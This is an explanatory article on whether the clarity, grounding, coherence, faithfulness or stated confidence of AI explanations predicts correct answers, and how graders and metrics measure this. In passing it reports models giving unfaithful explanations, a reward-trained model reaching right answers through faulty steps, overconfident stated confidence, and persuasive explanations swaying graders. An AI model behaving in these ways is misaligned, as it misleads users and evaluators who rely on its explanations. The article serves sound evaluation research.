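# Which measurable properties of AI explanations predict a correct answer

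## What it means for an explanation to predict a correct answer

AI systems that answer questions usually add an explanation, which here means the text a model gives to support its answer, whether it wrote that text before or after settling on the answer. Many readers cannot check the answer itself, so they judge it by how clear the explanation is, whether it points to evidence, whether its steps follow from one another and how confident it sounds. Researchers have measured qualities like these and tested whether answers are right more often when their explanations score high. If they are, the quality predicts correctness. An answer counts as correct if it matches the verified one, however good or bad the explanation is.

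*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) describes a quiz tournament question that asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. One AI agent answered carbon with 93% confidence, another answered nitrogen with 87%, and both explained their answers. Nitrogen is correct, because boron is element 5, fluorine is element 9 and nitrogen is element 7. The agent that answered carbon had set the problem up properly but made an arithmetic error. The human players had already worked out nitrogen themselves and kept that answer. A reader who remembers no chemistry would be in the typical position of having only the explanations and confidence figures to go on, and in this case the more confident agent was wrong.

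One such case proves little about stated confidence. A predictor describes a tendency across many answers, so it can fail on any particular question and still be useful.

### Four questions about one explanation

The features of an explanation predict a correct answer if explanations with those features tend to accompany correct answers. There are three separate questions about the agent's explanation for carbon: whether it is convincing, whether it reports how the agent actually arrived at carbon, and whether its reasoning is right. People easily take a "yes" to any of these three as a sign that the answer is right.

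Whether an explanation convinces people is what Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call its plausibility. It depends a good deal on who is reading. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2024), in *Properties and Challenges of LLM-Generated Explanations*, imagine someone who works out 0.5 + 0.5 × 10 as 11, because 0.5 + 0.5 is 1 and 1 + 10 is 11. They suggest that this could persuade a reader who does not know that multiplication comes before addition. (The right answer is 5.5. Ignoring the convention would actually give 10, so the explanation contains a second mistake, and it is easy to read straight past it.)

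Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, gave 14 AI models an image, a question about it and a proposed answer, and asked whether the answer was correct. Each model judged the same answers with and without an explanation, which GPT-5.4 mini had written to support the proposed answer, whether it was right or wrong. On average, the models rejected 42.4% of the wrong answers without explanations and 29.7% with a plain justification attached. Their rejection rate for right answers also fell, from 23.3% to 12.6%. The explanations made the models more likely to accept answers, but on average did not clearly improve their ability to tell right from wrong. Two of the newer models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, instead rejected more of the wrong answers when given explanations.

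Human readers who get no feedback are not obviously better at judging whether an explanation supports a correct answer. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which an assistant that was always wrong persuaded such people 48% of the time, and one that was always right persuaded them 38% of the time. Convincingness could still correlate with correctness in some settings, but this can't be assumed, since a fluent model can argue for either a correct or an incorrect answer.

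An explanation is faithful if it reports how the model reached its answer. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, give an unusually clear example of how to investigate this. They asked the model Gemma-3-27B to explain a script containing a small function that produces random numbers. The function's two inputs were named "max" and "min", but the arithmetic did not treat them as a maximum and a minimum. In 26 of 30 attempts, the model misstated the range of numbers the function could return. When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", without changing what the code does, the error appeared in 1 of 30 attempts. So the names were causing the mistake, and an explanation that went through the arithmetic without mentioning the names would have been unfaithful.

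Faithfulness and correctness overlap but are not the same. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) analysed 1,303 explanations that human annotators had judged for faithfulness. The explanations came from four models from 2024 and 2025: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash.

| Annotators' judgement | Right answer | Wrong answer |
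|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 682 | 281 |
| Unfaithful | 107 | 233 |

The answer was right for 71% of the explanations that annotators judged faithful and 31% of those they judged unfaithful. The gap is substantial, but 281 explanations seem to describe accurately the reasoning behind a wrong answer. The comparison also depends on annotators recognising faithfulness by reading, which Jacovi and Goldberg think people cannot do. They argue that anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation, so human ratings measure plausibility instead.

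Jacovi and Goldberg also describe a thought experiment in which explanations predict correctness perfectly without being faithful. A system "explains" each answer by highlighting the parts of the question that supposedly mattered. It highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. The highlighting shows nothing about how the system works, but a user would soon learn to accept the answers with highlighted words and reject the rest.

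The quality of the reasoning is also distinct from the correctness of the answer. A third agent might answer the boron question with nitrogen because nitrogen is the most common gas in air and so must sit in the middle of the light elements. The answer is right, but the reasoning is worthless. A fourth might write that boron is element 5, fluorine is element 7, the midpoint is 6, and element 6 is carbon. Each step follows from the one before, and anyone could understand the explanation in a few seconds, but the answer is wrong because fluorine is element 9.

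Both agents are invented, but real models also reach right answers through bad reasoning. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, collected examples from a small model, Qwen3-4B, which they had trained with rewards for correct final answers alone. Sometimes an error didn't affect the answer, as when the model found x = −5 instead of 5 but the question asked for the absolute value. Sometimes the correct expression appeared after several confused lines, with nothing leading up to it. Mang and colleagues suspect that the model had partly memorised such answers. They then tested stronger models on 32 problems that the small model had only ever got right through faulty reasoning, and found the same kind of false success in 4 of 29 cases for GPT-5 and 12 of 25 for o4-mini. Because the problems were picked to provoke the failure,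 these rates are little guide to how common it is in ordinary use.

A wrong step is even weaker evidence of a wrong answer in long reasoning traces, the intermediate text that some models produce before answering. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) mapped how the steps in such traces depend on one another and found that, in reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, most of the erroneous steps play no part in deriving the final answer. The model abandons the wrong approach and starts again from somewhere else. In *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning over supplied documents, 49.5% of the traces with at least one step that departed from the document still reached the correct answer. In some of these, the model had relied on prior knowledge that happened to agree with the document.

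### Four qualities that might track correctness

Researchers have scored explanations on dozens of properties. *Rubrik's Cube* (Galvan-Sosa, Gaudeau and colleagues, 2025) discards many others and keeps eight for a general-purpose rubric, from grammar to the plausibility of the evidence. Four properties matter most for predicting a correct answer, and each has reasonable arguments for and against it.

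Comprehensibility is how easily a reader can follow the explanation. It might predict a correct answer because clear reasoning is simple to explain, while a muddled explanation may be a sign of muddled reasoning. But language models write readable prose about almost anything, including things they have got wrong, and a correct answer to a hard question may need an explanation that is hard to follow. Comprehensibility is also hard to define, and Galvan-Sosa and colleagues left "clarity" out of their rubric as too vague. It is different from whether the *model* understood the question, which some studies rate as "question comprehension".

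Grounding is how far an explanation rests on evidence that someone could identify in the question, a document or an image. An answer that fits specific clues is more likely to be right than one that fits only a general impression of the topic. But a model can quote a clue accurately and draw the wrong conclusion from it, or answer correctly without citing any evidence.

An explanation is coherent when its steps fit together and the stated answer follows from them. Incoherence seems more informative than coherence. If the reasoning leads to nitrogen and the answer given is carbon, there is a mistake somewhere, but a fully coherent explanation can still be wrong, as it was when the invented agent took fluorine for element 7.

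Stated confidence is the certainty a model reports about its answer, as a number or in words. It would be an excellent predictor if models could detect when they were likely to be wrong and reported it accurately, but whether they do has to be tested. Stated confidence is also hard to compare across systems, because one agent's 93% may not mean the same as another's. In the boron example, a reader who chose the answer with the higher stated confidence would have chosen carbon.

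### Who uses a predictor

Someone deciding whether to trust a single answer needs a property they can see in the explanation and judge easily without knowing the correct answer. A rating that takes an expert ten minutes doesn't help them, and neither does a property that distinguishes right answers from wrong ones only over thousands of cases.

A property of explanations can be more useful for choosing which answers people should review than for judging a single answer. Suppose 200 of 1,000 answers are wrong and staff have time to check 100. If they choose at random, they will catch about 20 errors. If half of the 100 answers that score lowest on the property are wrong, checking those will catch 50. But an individual reader who sees a low score learns only that the answer is as likely to be right as wrong. For the other 900 answers, the chance of being right is about 83%, compared with 80%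 for all 1,000.

Developers have to decide whether to show users a percentage, a quotation from the source, the reasoning trace, or just the answer. Gor and colleagues recommend explanations that refer to specific clues in the question. A display can also change how much people rely on a system without helping them judge when to rely on it. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) found that explanations written by GPT-4o led people to follow AI predictions more often, whether those predictions were right or wrong. With the explanations, people's decisions were no more accurate than when they saw the prediction alone.

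### Predicting a correct answer and causing one

A property can predict correctness without doing anything to bring it about. Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, define a simple measure of the predictive relationship, which they call lift. For some behaviour *b* in a reasoning trace,

Lift(*b*) = P(correct | *b* present) − P(correct | *b* absent).

If 70% of the traces that show a behaviour end in a right answer, against 50% of those that do not, the behaviour's lift is 20 percentage points. In the small open language models that Nyandwi and colleagues studied, expressing doubt had a lift of about −14 points. GPT-4o could see the correct answers when it labelled the traces, which may have biased its labels. The negative lift doesn't show that removing expressions of doubt would make the models more accurate, because doubt may be more common on hard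 questions, which produce more wrong answers. Nyandwi and colleagues make the same point more generally, noting that a behaviour can have high lift because the model was already reasoning towards the right answer.

Gor and colleagues similarly warn that in their quiz data, an agent that reports high confidence may also be writing better explanations or answering easier questions.

The order in which a model writes its explanation and answer also matters. An explanation written after the answer can't have caused the answer to be right, and can only carry traces of whatever did. Reasoning written before the answer can affect it, because the model produces the answer with that text already in its context, and Kunz and Kuhlmann note that prompting for intermediate steps sometimes improves accuracy. Even then, a correlation between some feature of the reasoning and correctness is weak evidence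 that the feature helped. Better evidence comes from changing one thing, running the model again and counting the outcomes, as Karvonen and colleagues did when they renamed the two inputs.

A reader judging a single answer can rely on a property that accompanies correctness, whether or not it causes it. A developer trying to improve accuracy needs to know the difference. Suppose explanations that quote the question accompany right answers more often, so the developer instructs the model to quote the question every time. The quotations will then appear beside wrong answers too. Unless quoting itself improves the answers, accuracy will stay the same and readers will lose a useful signal of correctness.

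## Labelling answers and scoring explanations

Testing whether a property predicts correctness requires a label of right or wrong for each answer and a score for its explanation. Either can be mistaken. Random labelling errors mostly make a real relationship look weaker. Errors caused by the property itself are worse, as when a grader marks brief answers wrong because they are brief. The grader's bias would then make length seem to predict correctness even if it did not.

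### Matching the answer to a string

The simplest grading method is exact match. A program checks whether the model's answer is the same as the verified one, usually ignoring capitalization and punctuation. This works well for multiple-choice questions, but it would reject "element 7" as an answer to the boron question if the verified answer is "nitrogen".

A looser program accepts any response that contains the right string. If the string is "nitrogen", it accepts "The answer is nitrogen", but also "Carbon, because nitrogen comes one place later" and "It could be carbon, nitrogen or oxygen". Long responses and those that hedge between several answers are more likely to include the string by accident. With these labels, length and hedging could appear to predict correctness even if they are unrelated to it.

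*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) audited a grader of this type. Six models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, answered 41 questions about invented financial documents. They had to put each answer in a separate field, which leaves less room for accidental matches. A blind human review of 25 answers that the grader had passed found no mistakes, though with a sample that small, up to about 13% of the passes could still be wrong. The grader's main fault was rejecting right answers in wording that nobody had listed in advance, such as "$8.4M" where the verified answer was "$8.4 million".

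Answer-equivalence tools deal with this by treating different forms of an answer as equal, such as a date in two formats, a company's name and its stock ticker, or 1/2 and 0.5. When Sánchez added a few such rules, 46 answers changed from being marked wrong to being marked right. Rules that only add accepted forms can't change a verdict the other way, so the count doesn't prove that the new labels are better, and each rule could also accept wrong answers.

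The choice of grader changed some of the findings. When the models had to search the full collection, 72% of the answers that the original grader marked wrong had a stated confidence of 80 or more out of 100. Under a provisional automated regrading, this fell to about 50% because many of the confident answers turned out to be acceptable. The regrading also made errors. A human check of 34 verdicts that it had changed to "right" found 4 that should not have been changed.

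A different problem affected one question, whose verified answer included a detail the question didn't ask for. The grader passed 12 of 36 attempts, all of which included the detail and came from three of the six companies' models. The grader was working as designed, and rerunning it would have produced the same labels.

### Model graders and human experts

A model grader can recognise a right answer in wording that no list anticipated. It costs more than string matching and makes errors that are harder to foresee. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared a model grader's verdicts on GPT-4o's answers to legal questions with human verdicts on the same answers:

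| | Humans: right | Humans: wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Grader: right | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| Grader: wrong | 10.8% | 27.1% |

The grader and the humans agreed on 88.3% of answers. The grader rejected 15% of the answers that humans accepted, but accepted only 3% of the answers that humans rejected. Some of the answers it rejected were accurate but less specific than the official answer. A study using these labels might overstate how well detailed explanations predict correct answers, because the grader rejected some answers for lacking detail.

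Raw agreement also flatters a grader, since two raters who both say "right" most of the time will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance).

In the legal data, chance alone would produce about 55% agreement, so kappa is (0.883 − 0.553) ÷ (1 − 0.553), or about 0.74. Two human raters reached 0.88 with each other.

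Other graders may err in the opposite direction. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten reasoning models grade 600 question-and-answer pairs. Changing the grader's design seldom affected its accuracy much, but switching models changed their measure of leniency by up to 56.1 percentage points, and more detailed prompts lowered it by 28.9 points. Two graders can therefore be about equally accurate but mislabel different answers.

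The most effective safeguard is to give the grader a verified answer. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) collected human labels for 1,200 responses and compared them with the verdicts of several models. GPT-4o's agreement with the humans was 0.46 (where 1 is perfect agreement) on questions it could answer itself and 0.21 on those it could not. With a reference answer written by a person, the figures rose to 0.59 and 0.67. Qwen 2.5 7B, a much smaller model, did better with good references than GPT-4o did with model-written ones.

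The reference answers have to be right. MT-Bench, a widely used benchmark, used GPT-4's answers as the references for its 40 maths and reasoning questions, and Krumdick and colleagues found 15 of them wrong or inconsistent. One gave the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3) as 0, when the correct area is 3.

The choice of grader can matter very little when the grader has a verified answer and a full worked solution. In an economics exam described in *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), the estimated effect of a red herring on correctness was −0.150 when Grok 4.3 marked the answers and −0.152 when Gemini 3.1 Pro did.

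Human experts are the usual standard for checking all these methods, but they are slow and they disagree. Krumdick and colleagues showed each response and the reference answer to three analysts with finance degrees. All three agreed in 54% of cases. The researchers dropped the 13% of cases where there was no consensus or the consensus was "not sure", which made the dataset cleaner but probably also easier.

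The analysts were instructed to mark a whole response wrong if any part of it was wrong. That is a reasonable rule for judging a financial assistant, but it makes the quality of the explanation part of the label. A response that reached the right answer with one faulty step would count as wrong, so a property such as "contains no faulty steps" would predict correctness by definition. A study of which properties predict a correct answer should base the label on the final answer alone.

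### Counting features and comparing texts

The cheapest scores for explanations come from counting. A program can count words, look up how many of them are on a list of hedges, or apply a readability formula. One of the best known, Flesch reading ease, is

206.835 − 1.015 × (words ÷ sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables ÷ words),

and a higher score means easier reading. Here are two explanations for the boron question:

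- Boron is element 5 and fluorine is element 9, so the midpoint is 7, which is nitrogen.
- Boron is element 5 and fluorine is element 7, so the midpoint is 6, which is carbon.

Both explanations have 17 words. The right one has 27 syllables and scores about 55, while the wrong one has 26 and scores about 60. The wrong explanation is therefore rated easier to read, only because "carbon" is a syllable shorter than "nitrogen". Counting takes almost no effort and gives the same result every time, but it measures a surface feature that may have little to do with the quality of interest. For example, a count of hedges that includes "might" will also include the noun in "the might of the Roman army".

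Another set of methods compares the explanation with a second text. Word overlap is the share of words the two texts have in common. The two explanations above share 15 of their 17 words, or 88%, though they give different answers. Embedding similarity turns each text into a list of numbers, called a vector, and measures how closely the two vectors point in the same direction. It can match paraphrases that share no words, but it may also give these two explanations a high score because they are about the same thing.

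Entailment models are more useful for grounding. They take two passages and estimate whether the first supports the second, contradicts it or does neither. Given a reference entry that lists fluorine as element 9, the model should flag "fluorine is element 7" as a contradiction.

Newer classifiers do a similar job very cheaply. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested models that return only a verdict and a probability. One task was to find responses that contradicted a source text or went beyond it. Checking 2,675 responses cost $0.09 with one of these models, Perplexity Decider, and $10.97 with GPT-6 Sol. Both had a balanced accuracy (the average of their success rates on faulty and sound responses) of about 83%. But they made different errors, so a researcher who swapped one for the other to save money would get a rather different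 measure of grounding. Perplexity Decider missed 31.5% of the faulty responses and wrongly flagged 3.2% of the sound ones, while GPT-6 Sol missed 5.9% and wrongly flagged 28.8%.

With all these methods, the choice of the second text matters a lot. If it is the verified solution, explanations that reach the right answer will tend to resemble it more, so the score will partly measure correctness. Comparing the explanation with the question or a source document reveals much less about the correct answer.

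### Rating on a rubric

Qualities such as coherence are hard to count, so researchers ask people or model graders to rate them. The rubric by Galvan-Sosa and colleagues divides the rating into yes-or-no decisions. The rater checks whether the explanation states an action and a reason for it, then whether it meets six standards, including grammar, conciseness and coherence. One failure makes it a bad explanation and ends the evaluation. If it passes, the rater checks whether it offers evidence and whether that evidence is plausible.

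A numerical scale is more common. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) includes a rubric that scores the final answer as 1 or 0 and separately scores the reasoning from 0 to 5. The invented agent that chose nitrogen because it is the most common gas in air should get 1 for its answer and close to 0 for its reasoning.

Rubric ratings can capture things that counting misses. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 55,463 forecasts of world events that people had made and explained in writing. GPT-4o rated each explanation on 60 patterns of reasoning, such as whether the forecaster looked at how often similar events had happened before. A combined score from these ratings correlated at 0.19 with accuracy, compared with 0.06 for a combined score from older text-analysis methods.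 Both correlations are weak, but the accuracy of a single forecast depends partly on chance.

On the subset of explanations that people rated, their ratings correlated with forecast accuracy at only 0.07, compared with 0.23 for the model-based score. The raters seem to have favoured longer explanations. Their average ratings correlated at 0.62 with the square root of the word count, though length had almost no relationship with forecast accuracy.

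Model graders also favour some writing styles over others. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), a model grader and human readers compared pairs of stories. The grader preferred the reasoning model's story in 98.3% of pairs, while the human readers preferred it in 55.2%. The grader also tended to give higher marks to stories with shorter sentences. Fiction differs greatly from explanations of answers, but sentence length could also affect ratings of comprehensibility.

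Graders also differ in severity. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models score student essays and found that the harshest and most lenient were 219 points apart on a 1,000-point scale, although all 12 correlated about equally well with human scores. If one grader scores every explanation, a constant penalty leaves the ranking unchanged, but changing graders partway through a study can badly distort the results. Replacing a model with a newer version shifted scores by up to 133 points.

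Some failures come from the software around the grader. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a prompt that had lost its entire rubric. The grader produced text the program could not read, and the program silently recorded a 3 for every quality. Because human scores also clustered near the middle, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the automated system selected the broken prompt as an improvement. Graders may also refuse to answer. In *JudgeSense* (2026), one grader declined a quarter of the items in a test of relevance, while another declined none. Refusals are unlikely to be random, so leaving them out can bias the comparison.

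### How far raters agree

The usual check on ratings is whether different raters give similar ones. Krippendorff's alpha, a common measure, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for what chance would produce. Feustel, Rach and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI*, asked 9 AI experts and 11 lay people to rate explanations of automated decisions about loans and diabetes risk. Agreement depended heavily on the quality in question:

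| Quality | Alpha, experts | Alpha, lay raters |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Plausibility | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| Usefulness | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Factual correctness | 0.02 | 0.04 |

These figures overstate overall agreement, since they cover only the three raters in each group who agreed most. Even these raters agreed very little on whether explanations were factually correct.

Each explanation came in two versions, one from a fixed template and one from an OpenAI language model. Both groups found the language model's versions more coherent, plausible and useful, but they differed on factual correctness. Experts gave the templates 4.5 out of 5 and the language model 3.8. Lay raters gave them 3.6 and 3.8, a difference that could be due to chance. The experts were especially critical of explanations of which factors had influenced a decision, where the language model sometimes misread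 the chart.

The choice of rater should therefore depend on the property. Novices are the best judges of whether a novice can follow an explanation, because an expert fills in missing steps without noticing. Experts should judge whether its facts are right, with the source in front of them, and even they need a more precise question than "is this accurate?".

Experts can also disagree because the rubric doesn't cover the case. Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, had three examiners mark the same 15 answers to a mock Thai bar exam. Their overall alpha was 0.36. It was 0.75 for ten of the answers and −0.34, which is worse than chance, for the other five, all to the same question. The examiners disagreed over answers that reached the right conclusion without citing the decisive provision, because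 the official rules didn't settle how to mark them. Two examiners gave these answers 6 to 8 out of 10, and the third gave them 1 or 2.

Three leading models marked the same 15 answers with an alpha of 0.77. This was higher than the examiners' alpha, but the models agreed because they shared the majority's reading. None of the 26 model graders consistently marked as the strict examiner did. High agreement among graders shows that a rating is repeatable, but checking its accuracy requires verified labels, as *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) stresses. For a quality like coherence, the closest substitute is usually a set of careful human ratings. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found 13 studies that reported correlations between model graders and medical experts. The correlations ranged from 0.40 to 0.94, with a median of 0.69, and the lower ones were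 mostly for open-ended counselling and complex clinical text.

### When the grader can work out the answer

The explanation that ends in carbon deserves a high coherence rating because its steps fit together and lead to the stated answer. But a model grader can probably retrieve the fact that fluorine is element 9, and it may lower the rating for that reason. The coherence rating would then partly measure correctness.

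If a grader lowers the coherence ratings of even a small share of explanations because their answers are wrong, coherence can seem to predict correctness much better than it does. For example, 1,000 explanations might all be equally coherent, 800 with right answers and 200 with wrong ones. The grader recognises half of the wrong answers and takes a point off the coherence rating of each. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the right one then has the higher rating half the time and ties the other half. Counting ties as half, coherence seems to pick out the right answer 75% of the time, when the true figure is 50%. Coherence wouldn't help a reader who cannot recognise the wrong answers, because all the explanations would look equally coherent to them.

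Two findings make this kind of leak likely, though neither measures its size for coherence ratings. In *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) changed texts in 18 ways, each aimed at particular aspects of quality, and found that model graders confused one criterion with another. Sunkavalli found a halo effect, in which a general impression of an essay makes all its sub-scores more alike, but no good evidence that the effect was stronger in models than in trained people.

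An explanation's style can also affect whether graders judge its answer correct. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, inserted true but irrelevant facts into reasoning traces. The answers stayed the same, but nearly all the graders became more likely to mark them wrong.

Sometimes the rubric itself contributes to the problem. Under the 0-to-5 scale described above, graders are meant to rate how well a model reasons, not just whether its answer is correct, but the top mark is reserved for reasoning that is "fully correct". A grader that follows this rubric has to check the facts. Scoring each criterion in a separate call is a sensible precaution, and it halved the halo in Sunkavalli's test, but it can't fix this fault because the grader can work out the answer again in every call.

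Hiding the final answer from the grader helps only a little if the explanation gives it away. Deleting "which is nitrogen" still leaves a midpoint of 7, which identifies nitrogen, and a capable grader can check each step without seeing the conclusion. A better test is to change a fact and carry the change through the explanation. For example, if fluorine becomes element 7, the midpoint becomes 6 and the answer becomes carbon. The changed explanation is just as coherent as the original, so if its coherence rating drops, the grader is using its own knowledge.

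Another check is to use a grader that cannot solve the task. Results from Krumdick and colleagues suggest that such a grader has much less information about correctness that could influence its ratings. It has to fail on the questions in the study, so the researchers should test it on them before it grades any explanations. But weaker models may not follow the steps either, and Tu and colleagues found that they are easily swayed by fluent reasoning behind wrong answers. Their ratings may then measure fluency, even if knowledge of the correct answer no longer affects them.

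For forecasts, a neater solution is to use events that happened after the grader's training data ended. When Karvetski and colleagues scored forecasts of such events, the correlation with accuracy was 0.16, compared with 0.19 in the original data. The grader's memory of outcomes therefore probably explains little of their result.

The most widely applicable check is to measure what the grader can tell without the explanation. It sees only the question and the answer, and says whether the answer is right. The verdict then goes into the statistical model next to the rating:

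log-odds of a correct answer = *a* + *b* × coherence rating + *c* × answer-only verdict.

If *b* is large when the rating is used alone but close to zero once the verdict is included, the rating mostly reflected the grader's own opinion of the answer. If *b* stays large, coherence helps predict correctness beyond what the verdict already predicts. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) also use answer-only verdicts, sorting answers into four groups by whether the answer is right and whether the verdict was right. They give each group equal weight when they measure how well raters judge answers shown with explanations.

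A grader that reasons before it rates coherence should also reason before it gives its answer-only verdict, so that the verdict reflects everything it could have worked out while rating. Otherwise the control will be too weak, and some of the grader's knowledge of the answer will still count as coherence. In a test on 40 maths problems, three models were right 55% of the time on average when they gave their verdicts immediately and 85% when they could reason first. The gap is exaggerated, because Zhu and colleagues had chosen the problems so that immediate verdicts would often be wrong. A probability is also better than a plain yes or no, since a grader that is only slightly suspicious of an answer may still lower its rating.

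## Testing one property at a time

Once every answer has a label and every explanation a score, the simplest test is to look at one property alone. Suppose 600 of 1,000 answers are right and 400 are wrong, and a program records whether each explanation cites a clue from the question. The explanations cite a clue for 420 of the right answers and 160 of the wrong ones.

| | Right | Wrong | Share right |
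|---|---|---|---|
| Cites a clue | 420 | 160 | 72% |
| Cites no clue | 180 | 240 | 43% |
| All answers | 600 | 400 | 60% |

Citing a clue clearly goes with being right. There are several ways to put a number on how strongly, and they answer different questions.

### Odds and logistic regression

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The odds of a right answer are 420 to 160, or 2.625, with a citation and 180 to 240, or 0.75, without one. The odds ratio is 2.625 divided by 0.75, or 3.5, where 1 would mean no relationship. Answers with a citation are right 72% of the time and those without are right 43% of the time, so a citation makes a right answer 1.7 times as likely, though people often misread the odds ratio as "3.5 times as likely".

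Single-property logistic regression arrives at the same figure by a method that also works for word counts and ratings. It assumes that the logarithm of the odds rises or falls in a straight line as the property increases:

log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b* × *x*.

Here *p* is the chance that the answer is right and *x* is the property, which is 1 for an explanation with a citation and 0 for one without. The software finds the values of *a* and *b* that make the observed labels most probable. In the example, *a* is −0.29 (the logarithm of 0.75) and the coefficient *b* is 1.25 (the logarithm of 3.5). Rearranging the formula gives the predicted chance of a right answer,

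*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*a* + *b* × *x*)),

which comes to 72% with a citation and 43% without.

For a coherence rating from 1 to 5, the odds ratio describes the effect of one extra point, so it depends on the scale. An odds ratio of 1.5 per point amounts to 5.1 across the whole scale, so a researcher who rescales the same ratings to run from 0 to 1 will report 5.1 instead. The straight-line assumption can also hide a relationship. If very short and very long explanations both tend to accompany wrong answers, the best-fitting line may be almost flat, and length will seem not to matter.

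To classify each answer as right or wrong from its predicted chance, the researcher picks a cut-off, usually 50%. In the example, this gives the rule that an answer is right if its explanation cites a clue and wrong if it doesn't. The rule correctly classifies 420 right answers and 240 wrong ones, or 66% of the total. A cut-off of 75% would classify every answer as wrong, and one of 40% would classify every answer as right.

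### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) needs no cut-off. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher on the property than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. In the example, 70% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones have a citation. Only the right answer has a citation in 0.7 × 0.6 = 42% of pairs. Another 46% of pairs are ties, because both answers have a citation or neither does, and half of that is 23%. The AUROC is therefore 0.42 + 0.23 = 0.65, where 0.5 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation.

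AUROC uses only the order of the scores, which makes a word count in the hundreds comparable with a rating from 1 to 5. A large odds ratio can correspond to a modest AUROC. *Interpretation of Genetic Association Studies* considers a yes-or-no marker that detects 80% of the people with a disease. With an odds ratio of 10, the marker would also flag 29% of the people without the disease, and its AUROC would be 0.76. With an odds ratio of 50, its AUROC would still be only 0.86.

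A p-value is an even weaker guide to how useful a property is. It is the probability of seeing a relationship at least this strong if the property were unrelated to correctness, and for a relationship of a given strength, it shrinks as the dataset grows. Suppose a word appears in 51% of the explanations for right answers and 49% of those for wrong ones. The AUROC is 0.51, so the word is nearly useless as a predictor. With 1,000 answers the difference would probably not be statistically significant, but with 100,000 it almost certainly would be.

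Correlation measures how closely the property and correctness follow a straight line, from −1 to 1. For the citations, it is 0.30. Correlation is a familiar measure, but it changes with the share of answers that are right. If 80% of the answers were right and the citation rates stayed at 70% and 40%, the correlation would fall to 0.25, while the odds ratio and AUROC would stay the same.

### Calibration

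A word count is not a probability, so there is no sense in asking whether it is too high. Stated confidence is different. If a model reports 90% for a group of answers, about 90% of them should be right, and agreement of this kind is calibration. The most common measure is expected calibration error (ECE). The researcher sorts the answers into bins by confidence, such as 80–90% and 90–100%, takes the gap between average confidence and the share right in each bin, and averages the gaps:

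ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |share right in bin − average confidence in bin|.

Now suppose each of the 1,000 answers has a stated confidence of 60%. They all fall into one bin, where 60% of the answers are right, so the ECE is zero. The confidence is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, because it is the same for every answer. Every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) use this case in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* to argue that calibration alone is not enough.

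The Brier score reflects both calibration and separation. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. The table shows the three measures for three ways of assigning confidence to the same 1,000 answers.

| Stated confidence | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% for every answer | 0.50 | 0 | 0.240 |
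| 72% with a citation, 43% without | 0.65 | 0 | 0.219 |
| 90% with a citation, 70% without | 0.65 | 0.216 | 0.268 |

The last two rows rank the answers identically, but the confidence in the last row is far too high. Its Brier score is worse than that of the constant 60%, which contains no information about individual answers. The last row would still be better than the first for picking the riskiest answers to check.

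Real confidence scores can behave the same way. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) studied 554 turns in which GPT-4.1 placed a puzzle piece following a person's instructions. It chose the right piece 53% of the time, but the probabilities it assigned to its choices as it produced them averaged 97%. When the researchers asked it separately how likely each piece was to be the intended one, the ECE was 0.15 instead of 0.44. The AUROC hardly differed, at 0.65 and 0.64. These separate estimates had a Brier score of 0.253, slightly worse than the 0.249 that a constant confidence of 53% would have scored.

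Training can also improve calibration without improving separation. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen3-8B with a reward for well-calibrated confidence. Its ECE fell, but its AUROC did not rise.

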